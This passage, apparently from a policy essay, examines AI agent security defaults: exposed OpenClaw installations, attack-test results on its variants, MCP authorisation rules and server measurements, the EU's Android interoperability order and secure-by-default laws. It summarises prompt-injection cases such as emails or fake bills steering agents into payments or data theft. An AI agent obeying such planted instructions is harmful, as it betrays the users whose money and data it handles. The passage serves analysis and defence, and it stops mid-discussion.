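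The rules on who can reach the agent are much tighter. OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults of October 2026. On most chat channels, an unknown person who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and group chats must be on an allowlist. The maintainers call their defaults "conservative", which fairly describes the rules on who may talk to the agent, but not the May rules on what the agent may then do.

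### Thirty thousand exposed installations

Many users undid the network default within days. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports that the security company Bitsight scanned the whole internet daily from 27 January to 8 February, looking for the software under any of its three names on its usual port. Bitsight found more than 30,000 distinct installations in total, whereas its general scans had found almost 1,000 between 1 and 27 January.

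The 30,000 were not all online at once, and the scans would have missed anyone who had changed the port. But other counts are similar. Censys found 21,639 installations on 31 January, and the security firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Censys noted that most installations still required a token, so an exposed installation isn't necessarily open.

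Techzine reported that SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw for listening on every network by default. Censys and the maintainers say its gateway listens only to its own machine by default. The container images may explain part of the disagreement, if they already accepted outside connections in February.

Cruz gives a more convincing explanation. Suppose the shop's owner wants to reach her assistant from her phone. She rents a server and, during setup, picks the option that makes the gateway listen on every network. Her browser can't identify her device over an unencrypted connection, and the error message mentions a setting that removes the device check. She turns it on. The gateway still requires a token, but the token can be a single letter.

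Other users put a reverse proxy, a program that forwards outside traffic, in front of the gateway. The gateway then treated every visitor as local, which could leave it with no authentication. A private network would have been safer than either method, but it takes more work to set up. Like the Codex users who switched to full access, these people loosened a strict default because it blocked what they wanted.

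Official bodies quickly noticed the risks. MITRE (2026), an American nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, investigated a case from 25 January in which a researcher found hundreds of exposed control interfaces that attackers could use to steal credentials and run commands. Belgium's cybersecurity centre warned about critical vulnerabilities and how much access the agent requires, according to Techzine.

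### Fixes and the people who don't get them

The first release under the name OpenClaw removed the option to run the gateway without authentication. IT-Huset's *Phase 3 — Security*, a third-party guide, lists further changes from February and March. For example, the gateway began to allow unencrypted connections only within the same machine by default, and the maintainers closed a route out of the sandbox.

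Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). The high number partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes one flaw that shows why a local-only gateway isn't enough by itself. OpenClaw would read a gateway address from a web link, connect to it without asking the user, and send its authentication token there. An attacker with the token could take control of the agent.

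Fixes help only people who install them. Techzine reported that most of the installations SecurityScorecard found ran versions older than the patched release of 29 January. Cruz also saw Moltbot installations rise after the project had dropped that name, and those versions could still run with no authentication. Nobody can withdraw old copies of open-source code, whereas Google could hide outdated Android apps from new users.

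### Same agent, different package

Companies soon released ready-made versions of OpenClaw. Tencent's QClaw lets people control a computer through WeChat, and Zhipu's AutoClaw installs as a desktop app. Moonshot, MiniMax and Volcano Engine offer cloud versions. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 205 attack tests on the original and these five versions.

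The most useful comparison is between two packages running the same model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Attempts to spread to other machines succeeded 8.33% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time on KimiClaw, Moonshot's own package. Attempts to bring in outside resources for an attack succeeded 14.29% of the time on OpenClaw and 57.14% on KimiClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to KimiClaw letting the agent carry out longer chains of actions with fewer restrictions.

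The 205 tests cover 13 categories, an average of about 16 per category, so a few results can change these percentages a lot. An attack that succeeds on a rented cloud machine may also do less damage than the same attack on the owner's laptop. Still, the differences are large, and they give reason to doubt that a big company's version will be safer. KimiClaw filters out messages that contain certain sensitive terms, such as the path to a system's password file. But the filter, as described, checks what the user types, so it wouldn't catch an instruction planted in a web page.

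Other packages sandbox the agent. NVIDIA's NemoClaw blocks unlisted sites and limits where the agent can write, according to NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls*. Microsoft helped build a Windows app that uses Microsoft's own containers, according to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*. Docker also supports OpenClaw in its sandboxes. Users' protection therefore depends on which package they pick, and those who pick QClaw because they use WeChat probably haven't compared how packages sandbox the agent.

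Defaults also spread without a company packaging them. CoderClaw's *Sandbox vs Tool Policy vs Elevated* lists the same sandbox modes as OpenClaw, including "off", under the same setting name. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes proprietary agents as often inspired by projects like OpenClaw or forked from them (built on a separate copy of the code). If so, some people use OpenClaw's code, and live with its maintainers' choices, without knowing it.

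### How MCP connects an agent to a tool

MCP is a set of rules that developers write their own software to follow. Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million downloads a month of MCP development kits. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so this isn't a count of users, but it suggests that MCP is very widely used.

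The protocol defines three roles. The host is the application that contains the model, such as a coding agent. The server offers tools, such as one for looking up an order. The client is a component of the host that connects to exactly one server, so if the web shop's agent uses an order database and a code-hosting service, the host creates two clients.

The client first asks its server for a list of tools. The model picks a tool from it, the client sends the request, and the server returns a result. This gives two places to apply permissions. The host can ask a person for approval before the client sends the request, and the server can check who is making the request before it responds.

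### What the specification requires

The current Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026. It uses "MUST" for requirements, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" or "OPTIONAL" for free choices. Its main rules on permissions are in *Authorization* (2026) and *Tools* (2026).

| Rule | Strength | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Support authorisation at all | Optional | Server and client |
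| Follow MCP's authorisation rules when using it over the web | Recommended | Server and client |
| Accept only access tokens issued for this server | Required if the server uses MCP's authorisation | Server |
| Check inputs and have "proper access controls" | Required | Server |
| Let a person refuse tool calls | Recommended | Host |
| Ask for confirmation of sensitive operations | Recommended | Client |
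| Distrust a tool's labels unless the server is trusted | Required | Client |

There are good reasons to make authorisation optional. A server that runs on the user's own laptop can take its credentials from that machine, and a public weather service may not need to identify its users. But developers can also omit authorisation from a server that holds customer records. The requirement for "proper access controls" ought to cover that case, although it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement.

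The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has weaker rules on consent than it appears to. The overview in its June draft states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is in lower case, and the specification gives the word its special force only in capitals, though most readers would take the sentence as binding. The overview also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A server normally can't tell whether a person approved a request or the host sent it automatically, so in practice the makers of each host decide how often to ask.

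The rule about labels matters for hosts such as Codex, which rely on labels to recognise destructive calls. A host that follows the specification shouldn't assume a call is safe just because an unknown server didn't label it.

The maintainers have made consent mandatory in at least one narrow case, when a server acts as a proxy for a third-party service. An attacker could register a new client with the proxy and exploit the approval a user had earlier given to a legitimate client. The November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore required these proxies to obtain consent separately for each client.

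### How many servers check who is asking

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how server operators use this freedom. They took 28,715 likely addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these and found one mistake.

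| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, which lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. A fixed token works more like a shared password.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% figure probably sounds worse than it is. One, however, was a company's internal customer database that had gone online without authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

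OAuth didn't guarantee safety either. All 119 OAuth servers that the researchers could fully test had at least one flaw. The researchers chose servers that let new clients register automatically, so the sample isn't random, and flaws in that feature affected 96.6% of the servers. The July specification keeps automatic registration only for compatibility with older systems.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 audited servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in how the studies found their servers. Both studies count a forgotten demo the same as a busy commercial service, so neither measures what share of agents' requests goes to unprotected servers.

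Where a developer hosts a server seems to strongly affect whether it requires authentication. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 56 servers on Smithery, a commercial platform that puts a login system in front of the servers it hosts. Of these, 53 required authentication and the other three failed to connect properly. Among 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten required authentication and seven were open. Careful developers may prefer Smithery, and 20 servers is a small sample, but the simplest explanation is that developers kept the platform's default login system, which Smithery provided without any change to MCP.

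But Sohail also points out that when a server requires a login, an outside scanner can't read its tool descriptions to check them for planted instructions.

### Who decides what MCP requires

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. OrchestKit's *mcp patterns*, a developer's guide, lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as the Agentic AI Foundation's platinum members, the tier that pays the most.

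MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction, while the foundation's governing board handles money and new projects. Anyone can write a Specification Enhancement Proposal, a numbered document that argues for a change. Working groups on particular subjects develop many of the proposals, and the maintainers accept or reject them without a vote by the foundation's paying members.

An individual can propose making authorisation mandatory, but a company that pays engineers to attend working groups every week will have more influence than a volunteer. Several platinum members also make major hosts, so they have a reason to keep consent a recommendation rather than accept a stricter rule that would apply to their own products. They also have a decent technical argument, since servers can't check whether a host complies and a requirement would therefore do little to stop a careless one.

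Under the July revision, clients must check which login service sent a response whenever the response names it, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. This makes it harder for an attacker to substitute a different service. Login services still only "SHOULD" include the name, but the maintainers expect to change that to "MUST" in a later version. Like Google's yearly increase in the minimum Android version, this gradual tightening gives developers time to adapt. So far the maintainers have tightened the rules for servers that use authorisation, but servers can still choose whether to use it.

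### Does open code spread control?

OpenClaw's open-source licence lets a developer who dislikes its defaults fork the project, turn the sandbox on and publish the result the same day. Developers outside Apple have no such option with the permission rules in iOS.

Maintaining the fork is much harder. In May, OpenClaw's developers made about 540 commits a day. A fork's maintainer has to merge those changes or miss security fixes, and several new advisories came out each day in the spring. A stricter fork may also break the skills that attract people to OpenClaw. Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged access, such as shell commands or network use, in 85.06% of the skills they could read. Their detector only matches text, so the figure surely includes some skills that would already run in a sandbox, but many others would need changes.

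Compatibility is the main obstacle to changing MCP. Suppose a developer publishes a version that requires every request to carry proof that a person approved it. A shop that adopted this version would have to turn away every agent that used ordinary MCP, which is nearly all of them. With few shops using it, agent makers would have no reason to support it, so even an excellent version could fail to spread.

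But this penalty applies to changes in how the two sides communicate, and many stricter permissions don't require such changes. A server can require OAuth, as Smithery did, and a host can ask before every call, while both still follow the standard. NemoClaw similarly restricts OpenClaw from the outside, so NVIDIA doesn't have to maintain a rival version of the whole agent. I think these restrictions are the best evidence that openness spreads control, better than the existence of forks.

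However, most of that control has gone to other companies. Tencent, Moonshot, NVIDIA and Microsoft have the staff to package OpenClaw, and Smithery has the servers to put a login in front of MCP tools. Users benefit from having a choice of vendors, but they are no more likely to write a policy than before.

Open code also lets outsiders inspect the defaults. The advisories show that researchers did, but attackers can read the code too. Cruz quotes the operator of a decoy OpenClaw server who saw the first probes within minutes, some with commands that matched the source code. People have also looked at far less than there is to inspect. On ClawHub, 77.86% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, and the registry's three automatic scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked.

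The number of people running the main release is uncertain. Censys searched for the page titles of the original software, so a fork with a new name wouldn't appear in its count. But the maintainers' choices still reach many of the forks. If OpenClaw turned its sandbox on by default, every fork that merges its code would receive the change unless the fork's developers reversed it.

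## Android and the Digital Markets Act: which assistants get access

Anyone can copy OpenClaw and change its defaults. But a company that wants its assistant to work as well on Android as Google's Gemini does needs access that only Google can grant. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival assistants, most of them by August 2027. Google says the order will weaken Android's security and is challenging it in court.

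### The access an assistant needs

An ordinary Android app may ask for the camera or the user's location but mostly stays out of other apps, whereas an assistant has to work across them. It depends on the operating system for every step of a request like "tell Marie I'll be late": hearing it, working out which Marie and which meeting, opening a messaging app and sending the text.

In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) describes the Android features Google had kept for itself. Other developers couldn't use the signal-processing chip that listens continuously for "Hey Google". A long press on the home button opened Google's tools and gave them access to what was on the screen. Only the default assistant could search the data that apps store centrally on the phone, and only one assistant could be the default. Only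 Gemini could use the tool for operating other apps.

A malicious developer could use these features to harm users, and prompt injection could make even an honest developer's assistant do so. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) names rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as the key risks. So Google has a real safety reason to limit access, but also a strong commercial one. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones, and most people carry only one phone, so a rival has few other ways to reach those users.

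### The duty and its exception

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to gatekeepers, which are large platform companies designated by the Commission. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies effective interoperability, free of charge, with the hardware and software features its own services can use. On Android, this means a rival's assistant must be able to work with those features as well as Gemini does. The Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse of dominance first, which the French and Italian authorities had to do over Apple's tracking prompt.

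Under a safety exception, a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, assistant or features, but it has to justify them. A total refusal should fail if a narrower safeguard would work.

The meaning of "integrity" is less clear. If a manipulated assistant sends someone's savings to a thief, the operating system may still be working correctly, so a narrow reading of the exception might not cover the harm that worries people most.

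### From the draft to the final decision

The Commission opened specification proceedings on 27 January 2026, which give it six months to spell out how a gatekeeper must comply. It can't impose fines at this stage, but its final decision is binding.

The European Commission published draft measures on 27 April and took comments until 13 May. According to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, the Commission doesn't publish the replies. Rival developers' comments therefore stayed confidential unless the developers released them, and the public debate relied more on companies and think tanks that published their own views.

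Apple (2026) objected that the draft would give any app access to the microphone, the screen and other apps, with user consent as almost the only safeguard. It doubted that people could keep track of permissions held by several assistants at once, and the Android studies give some reason to agree. It also objected that Google would be unable to exclude a developer it knew was misbehaving. Apple has an interest in the outcome because the same duty applies to the iPhone.

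Apple suggested that rival assistants send their requests to a trusted agent built into the operating system, which would check and carry out each one. This arrangement could enforce useful limits, but every rival would have to depend on a competitor's agent and show it their users' requests.

*The DMA Compliance Trap*, an April 2026 briefing from the think tank EPICENTER, proposed opening app-level access to everyone but requiring certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for deep system access. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, called the draft rules on voice and button access flawed. Scott Morton, by contrast, considered the draft well targeted and thought it could prevent a monopoly without a long antitrust case.

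The final decision, on 16 July, partly accommodated the critics by delaying most deadlines from January to August 2027 and allowing Google to require certification for five features. Google still objected, warning that deep permissions for outside apps would bypass hardware safety protections (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*).

On 28 September, Google asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the decision. Digital Policy Alert still listed the case as under appeal in early December. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the decision, so Google has to keep preparing the changes unless the court orders otherwise.

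### What rivals get, and on what conditions

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out the 11 features.

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open over the current app and use information from the screen | No |
| Always-on wake word | Respond to its own phrase, even when the screen is off | No |
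| Central store of app data | Search data that apps and the user have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions without being asked, based on the screen and sensors | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate an app in a separate virtual window | Yes |
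| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Use models such as Gemini Nano on equal terms | No |
| Its own on-device models | Run them with the same hardware access as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Access is free, and users decide which assistants may use which features. Google can't add unnecessary warnings or settings for rivals, or require a rival to become the default assistant before it gets access. When Google adds new functions to these features, it must make them available to rivals as soon as its own services get them. Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

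*Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, explains the certification rules. An assistant may have to show that it is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", that it has advanced reasoning abilities, and that its developer keeps up with new vulnerabilities. Google can't add commercial requirements.

Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May. It must accept applications from that day, and each assessment may take up to four weeks. A developer who applies immediately should have an answer by the end of May, two months before the deadline for opening the features.

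The Commission says independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google. But Google approves those certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm. Google therefore largely makes the initial decision about whether its own safety objections are sound, although the Commission and the courts can review its actions.

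Surprisingly, the restricted features do not include ambient data. A live feed from the microphone and camera is among the most sensitive data a phone can provide, yet the decision relies on user consent and Google's general right to protect integrity.

### A rival assistant and a banking app

Suppose that in autumn 2027 Claire asks a rival assistant to pay her electricity bill through her bank's app. The assistant could do this in two ways.

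With structured integration, the bank would offer a "pay a bill" function for assistants to call. Both the bank and Claire would have to allow the task. This is the safer route because the bank knows exactly what the assistant is requesting and can ask for Claire's fingerprint before sending the money.

If the bank offers no such function, the assistant could use screen automation to open the app in a virtual window and tap through it as Claire would. The European Commission mentions the user's consent for this feature but not the app developer's. The bank may object, as Amazon did with Perplexity's shopping agent, that a customer's permission shouldn't be enough.

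Google can require certification for either route. Suppose Google rejects the assistant because it sometimes follows planted instructions. Google's criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, so the fairest test would be to run the same attacks against Gemini. If the assistant resisted them as well as Gemini did, Google would struggle to defend the rejection. The developer could appeal to the body Google appointed, then complain to the Commission, which can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DMA. But this could take far longer than the four-week assessment, and Claire might be using Gemini by then.

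Google could instead bar every assistant, including Gemini, from operating banking apps. A rule that also restricts Google's own product is much easier to defend as a safety measure, but a rival might still object. Apple argues that Article 6(7) doesn't cover uses that the gatekeeper doesn't pursue itself, but the Commission said in its 2025 decision on Apple that the duty isn't limited to particular uses once a feature is available to the gatekeeper. If the Commission is right, Google would have to justify the ban under the integrity exception.

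Even if Google certifies the assistant and Claire consents, a fake bill in her email could trick the assistant into paying a criminal. Certification can reduce this risk but can't eliminate it. Google could also require every assistant to show Claire the recipient and amount before paying, as long as Gemini had to do the same.

In its reply to the draft, Apple gave a different banking example, in which a malicious assistant could display a fake login page over the bank's app and steal the password. Certification wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the long-press feature isn't on the restricted list. The danger is real, but Claire would have to install and open the malicious assistant first. The decision also didn't create this danger, since Android already lets apps draw over others if the user turns on a special permission.

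### The stricter line against Apple

The Commission issued its first two specification decisions in March 2025, both against Apple. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one covered nine iPhone features for connected devices, such as showing notifications on other companies' smartwatches. The other covered how Apple handles developers' requests for access.

The Commission gave Apple much less discretion than it later gave Google. According to Wolters Kluwer, it said that the decision about who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It also found that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusing access but had settled on integrity alone. Apple couldn't exclude a company just because Apple didn't trust it, since nobody else could verify that judgement.

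The Commission's approach to connected devices is hard to reconcile with letting Google assess whether a rival's developer keeps up with AI vulnerabilities. Wolters Kluwer calls this a "blatant contradiction", but thinks the Commission probably sees AI assistants as riskier than connected devices. That distinction makes sense. A smartwatch might leak a notification, but text in an email could trick an AI assistant into making a payment. The legal difficulty is that Article 6(7) has the same wording for both.

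On 8 July 2026 the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026). Apple had also argued that the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) was unlawful, but the court didn't rule on that, so the question remains open. PPC Land's *Apple loses App Store and iOS gatekeeper appeal at EU court* explains that the designation rested on Article 3, and the interoperability duty applies only after designation.

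Crofts's *EU’s gatekeeper law survives ‘illegality’ attack; Apple will get another swing* (2026) pointed out that Apple will get another chance. Apple is also challenging the two 2025 decisions directly. It argues that the Commission exceeded its powers and breached fundamental rights, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025). *Legal Corner* (2026), by the free software campaign group FSFE, described the interoperability challenge as still open in late July. A ruling for Apple could also help Google, because both companies' obligations rest on the same article.

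### Is safety a pretext, or is the mandate too early?

Google's restrictions on these features before the order are the best evidence that safety can serve as a pretext. The Commission found that many of them were unavailable to user-installed assistants on Android. If security had been the only concern, Google could have published a standard and admitted any assistant that met it, but it took a binding decision to make Google set up such a programme.

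Google's record also gives regulators reason to be suspicious of its security warnings, though it doesn't prove that the warnings are insincere. In July 2026 the EU's highest court upheld a €4.125 billion competition fine against Google, and the Commission fined it another €890 million for two breaches of the DMA, according to Houthoff's *Google fined* (2026). Scott Morton compares the restrictions on assistants to the deals that made Google the default search engine on most phones.

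There is also good evidence that agents aren't ready for such deep access. Apple cites a flaw disclosed in January 2026 that let a malicious email take over Microsoft's Copilot and extract personal data. In March, researchers showed that excessive default permissions in Google's Vertex AI platform could let a compromised model reach an entire project's data. Apple also cites a 2017 Burger King advert that deliberately set off viewers' Google Home speakers by saying "OK Google".

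All three incidents involved products from Microsoft or Google, which both make operating systems. They show that agents and voice assistants can be unsafe, but not that rivals' products are less safe than platform owners'. On this evidence, Google should limit Gemini as well as rival assistants.

A better argument against the mandate is that every additional assistant gives attackers another way in. This risk is real because the decision deliberately lets several assistants run side by side, although someone who replaced Gemini with a safer assistant would reduce their risk.

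The final decision deals with this risk better than the draft did. Google must publish its certification terms before the features open, and it can suspend a harmful assistant. Nobody yet knows how demanding the terms will be, and there is no agreed test for "adequately hardened". Since no defence reliably stops every planted instruction, a strict enough standard would exclude every assistant, including Gemini.

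The decision does less to prevent Google from using safety as a pretext. The draft would have required Google to supply monthly progress reports for publication, but the final decision requires public versions of most reports only if the Commission asks for them, so rivals will find it harder to spot delays. Publishing the results of identical security tests on Gemini and its rivals would help rivals challenge unfair rejections and show users which assistants are safest.

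Even with equal access, phone makers can still preinstall an assistant, make it the default and charge for that position. If most people keep the assistant that comes with the phone, Gemini could remain far more widely used than its rivals even if they all pass certification.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's CMA has investigated Google's and Apple's mobile platforms. According to the CMA's *Google's mobile platform*, in March 2025 it asked app developers about barriers to new apps and features, and in July it published a roadmap of possible measures. In October 2025 it designated both companies under a British law similar to the DMA. The CMA can now set rules on access for assistants, but neither the roadmap nor the designation sets such rules by itself.

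In September 2025, a US judge in the government's case over Google's search monopoly barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini. The ruling limits how Google gets its assistant onto phones, but it doesn't require Android to give rivals the same features. EPICENTER notes that the US administration has called EU digital rules discriminatory and proposed trade retaliation.

The Commission's decision doesn't require Google to open these features outside the EU, so from August 2027 the same assistant might be able to operate other apps on a phone in Paris but not on one in London or New York.

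## Secure by default: how a vendor's setting can become a legal duty

The Commission's order on Android names one company and lists what it must do. Most defaults gain force more gradually. Developers may copy a default to save work, as some projects did with OpenClaw's sandbox modes. A default becomes expected when buyers, insurers or courts ask anyone who departs from it to explain why, and enforceable when somebody can penalise them for it.

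Companies can sometimes enforce default settings without a new law. Google withholds its services from phone makers that change Android's permission prompts, and an employer can lock Codex's settings for its staff. But these rules apply only to those who deal with Google or work for that employer. Legislation can bind everyone who sells a product in a country, as it eventually did with factory passwords.

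### How shared factory passwords became illegal

Makers of internet-connected cameras and routers used to ship many units with the same login. In 2016, attackers exploited this with Mirai, malicious software that took over such devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. The first version tried only 64 well-known username and password combinations, but Mirai infected over 600,000 devices at its peak, according to *Governance of the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020).

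The UK government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines in 2018. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's technology department (DSIT), describes these steps.

Few manufacturers followed the code voluntarily, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group. Many told the government they would rather be regulated than compete on security. This makes sense because shoppers can't easily compare the security of two cameras. A maker that pays for better passwords therefore gains little unless its rivals have to do the same.

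The UK's ban on shared default passwords for connectable products took effect on 29 April 2024, under a law Parliament passed in December 2022. The UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) require each password to be unique to the product or chosen by the user. Makers can't meet the rule with a simple series such as "password1" and "password2". *The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation* explains that they can still use a shared password to start a new device, but only to reach the step where the user gets one that meets the rule. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

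A manufacturer that follows the password provisions of the ETSI standard automatically complies with the UK rule. The regulations cite the June 2020 version, so ETSI can't change UK law by revising its standard. The government has since accepted certain Japanese and Singaporean security labels as well.

Manufacturers had copied shared passwords for years before Parliament banned them. The enforceable rule came from a government code that most of the industry had ignored. The example is encouraging for people who want safer defaults, but it doesn't show that a popular vendor setting turns into law.

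### What the ban changed

The evidence on the ban's effects is still limited. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government was asking businesses about their experience for an interim review. The regulations require a first full report by April 2029.

DSIT surveyed manufacturers shortly before the ban, and 17 of the 33 that took part already met the password rule for all their products. The true share may have been lower, because some of the 394 manufacturers the researchers had identified declined to take part, fearing the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply. Still, a separate check of public information on 70 companies found that 46% complied at least partly. Many companies had therefore changed their passwords before anyone could fine them, perhaps because they knew the law was coming.

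*Am I Just Dumb?* (Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2026) examined six devices from Amazon's bestseller lists of January 2025 and found no password shared across units. It also cites an earlier study of 170 devices with available manuals, in which 4.7% of the manuals described a default password. These figures suggest that the practice is now uncommon, but they can't show that the UK ban caused the decline, because the researchers bought their devices in the Netherlands and many products now rely on an online account instead of a password on the device.

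The ban may have helped Dutch buyers anyway. In *The UK Bans Default Passwords* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out that California had passed a ban on default passwords in 2018 that took effect in 2020, and argued that such laws benefit people everywhere. A manufacturer that has redesigned a camera for one market has little reason to keep making the old version for others.

Van Harten and colleagues' main experiment is better evidence of why a safe default beats advice. They gave 28 people the official advice to change the default password, and each person tried it on three of the devices. In the 84 attempts, nobody concluded that the advice didn't apply. In 50, people found the password for their online account instead, and in 49 of those they believed they had followed the advice. Deployers could easily make a similar mistake with agents, such as listing permitted sites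 in Codex without turning on the proxy that enforces the list.

The UK law also requires manufacturers to publish a way to report security flaws. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of manufacturers worldwide that did so rose from 24% in 2023 to 40.5% in 2025. In a sample of popular products at UK retailers, the share was 86% in 2025, compared with about 77% in both the United States and the rest of Europe.

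The UK's lead suggests that the law helped. But the American figure had risen from 45% in a single year without a similar federal law, so either global brands were following the UK rules abroad or something else was also pushing companies to change. Obscure brands lag far behind. Of the 68 manufacturers that Panesar and colleagues added in 2025, only 16 offered a way to report flaws. Hiverlab quotes the study's conclusion that legislation "may be the only way" to deal with the many vulnerable devices from smaller brands.

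The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the UK law. Its *Delivery Report 2025/26* counts over 100 product assessments and checks of more than 200 manufacturers' policies on reporting flaws, but gives no compliance rate. OPSS's list of enforcement actions from October 2025 has headings for construction products and product safety, but none specifically for connected devices. The ban is enforceable, but manufacturers have seen little public evidence of penalties.

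The government has now begun the same process for devices sold to businesses. techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026) reports that the government plans a voluntary code and will also consider regulation.

### The EU's duty to ship a secure default

The UK rule bans one bad setting, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the whole configuration. The Act applies to hardware and software whose expected use includes a data connection to a device or network, as Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) explains. Under Annex I, manufacturers must supply these products "with a secure by default configuration", based on an assessment of the product's risks.

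A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to a different configuration only for a tailor-made product, so the vendor of an agent that anyone can download can't avoid the duty through its standard terms. The Act requires the vendor to supply a secure configuration, but deployers and other users can still change the settings afterwards.

The Act doesn't say which settings are secure. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tried to fill in the details. *RTFM* (2024) quotes it as saying that default settings should give "a reasonable level of security for each item" and that users should be able to reset the product to them. An engineer configuring an agent's network access would need much more specific guidance.

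Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product meeting it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers can prove compliance another way, but most will probably prefer to rely on the presumption, so a voluntary standard can become the expected way to meet an enforceable duty.

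ETSI put 17 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act into its approval process in August 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The first European standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*).

The Act applies in stages, which DLA Piper lists:

- Since 11 June 2026, the rules on organisations that assess products have applied.
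- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.
- From 11 December 2027, nearly everything else will apply, including the duty to ship a secure default.

On 7 December 2026, Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* still gave December 2027 as the Act's main date and noted that large technology companies were voicing alarm. The Commission adopted guidance on the Act in July 2026, but the guidance isn't legally binding (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026) and didn't move any deadlines. Until December 2027, an agent vendor can ship a loose default in Europe without breaching this part of the Act.

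### What the maker of an agent would have to do

An agent that runs on a laptop almost certainly counts as a product under the Act. The law firm BCLP notes that the definition of software covers practically any computer code, and agents need a network connection to reach their models. It is less clear whether an agent that runs entirely on its vendor's servers counts, since the Act covers remote processing only when it supports a product.

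The manufacturer would start with the risk assessment. It could hardly leave planted instructions out of the assessment for the web shop's coding agent, because the attack is so well known. It would then have to justify its default for each kind of access.

Access to login keys, which neither Codex nor Claude Code blocks by default, would be difficult to defend.

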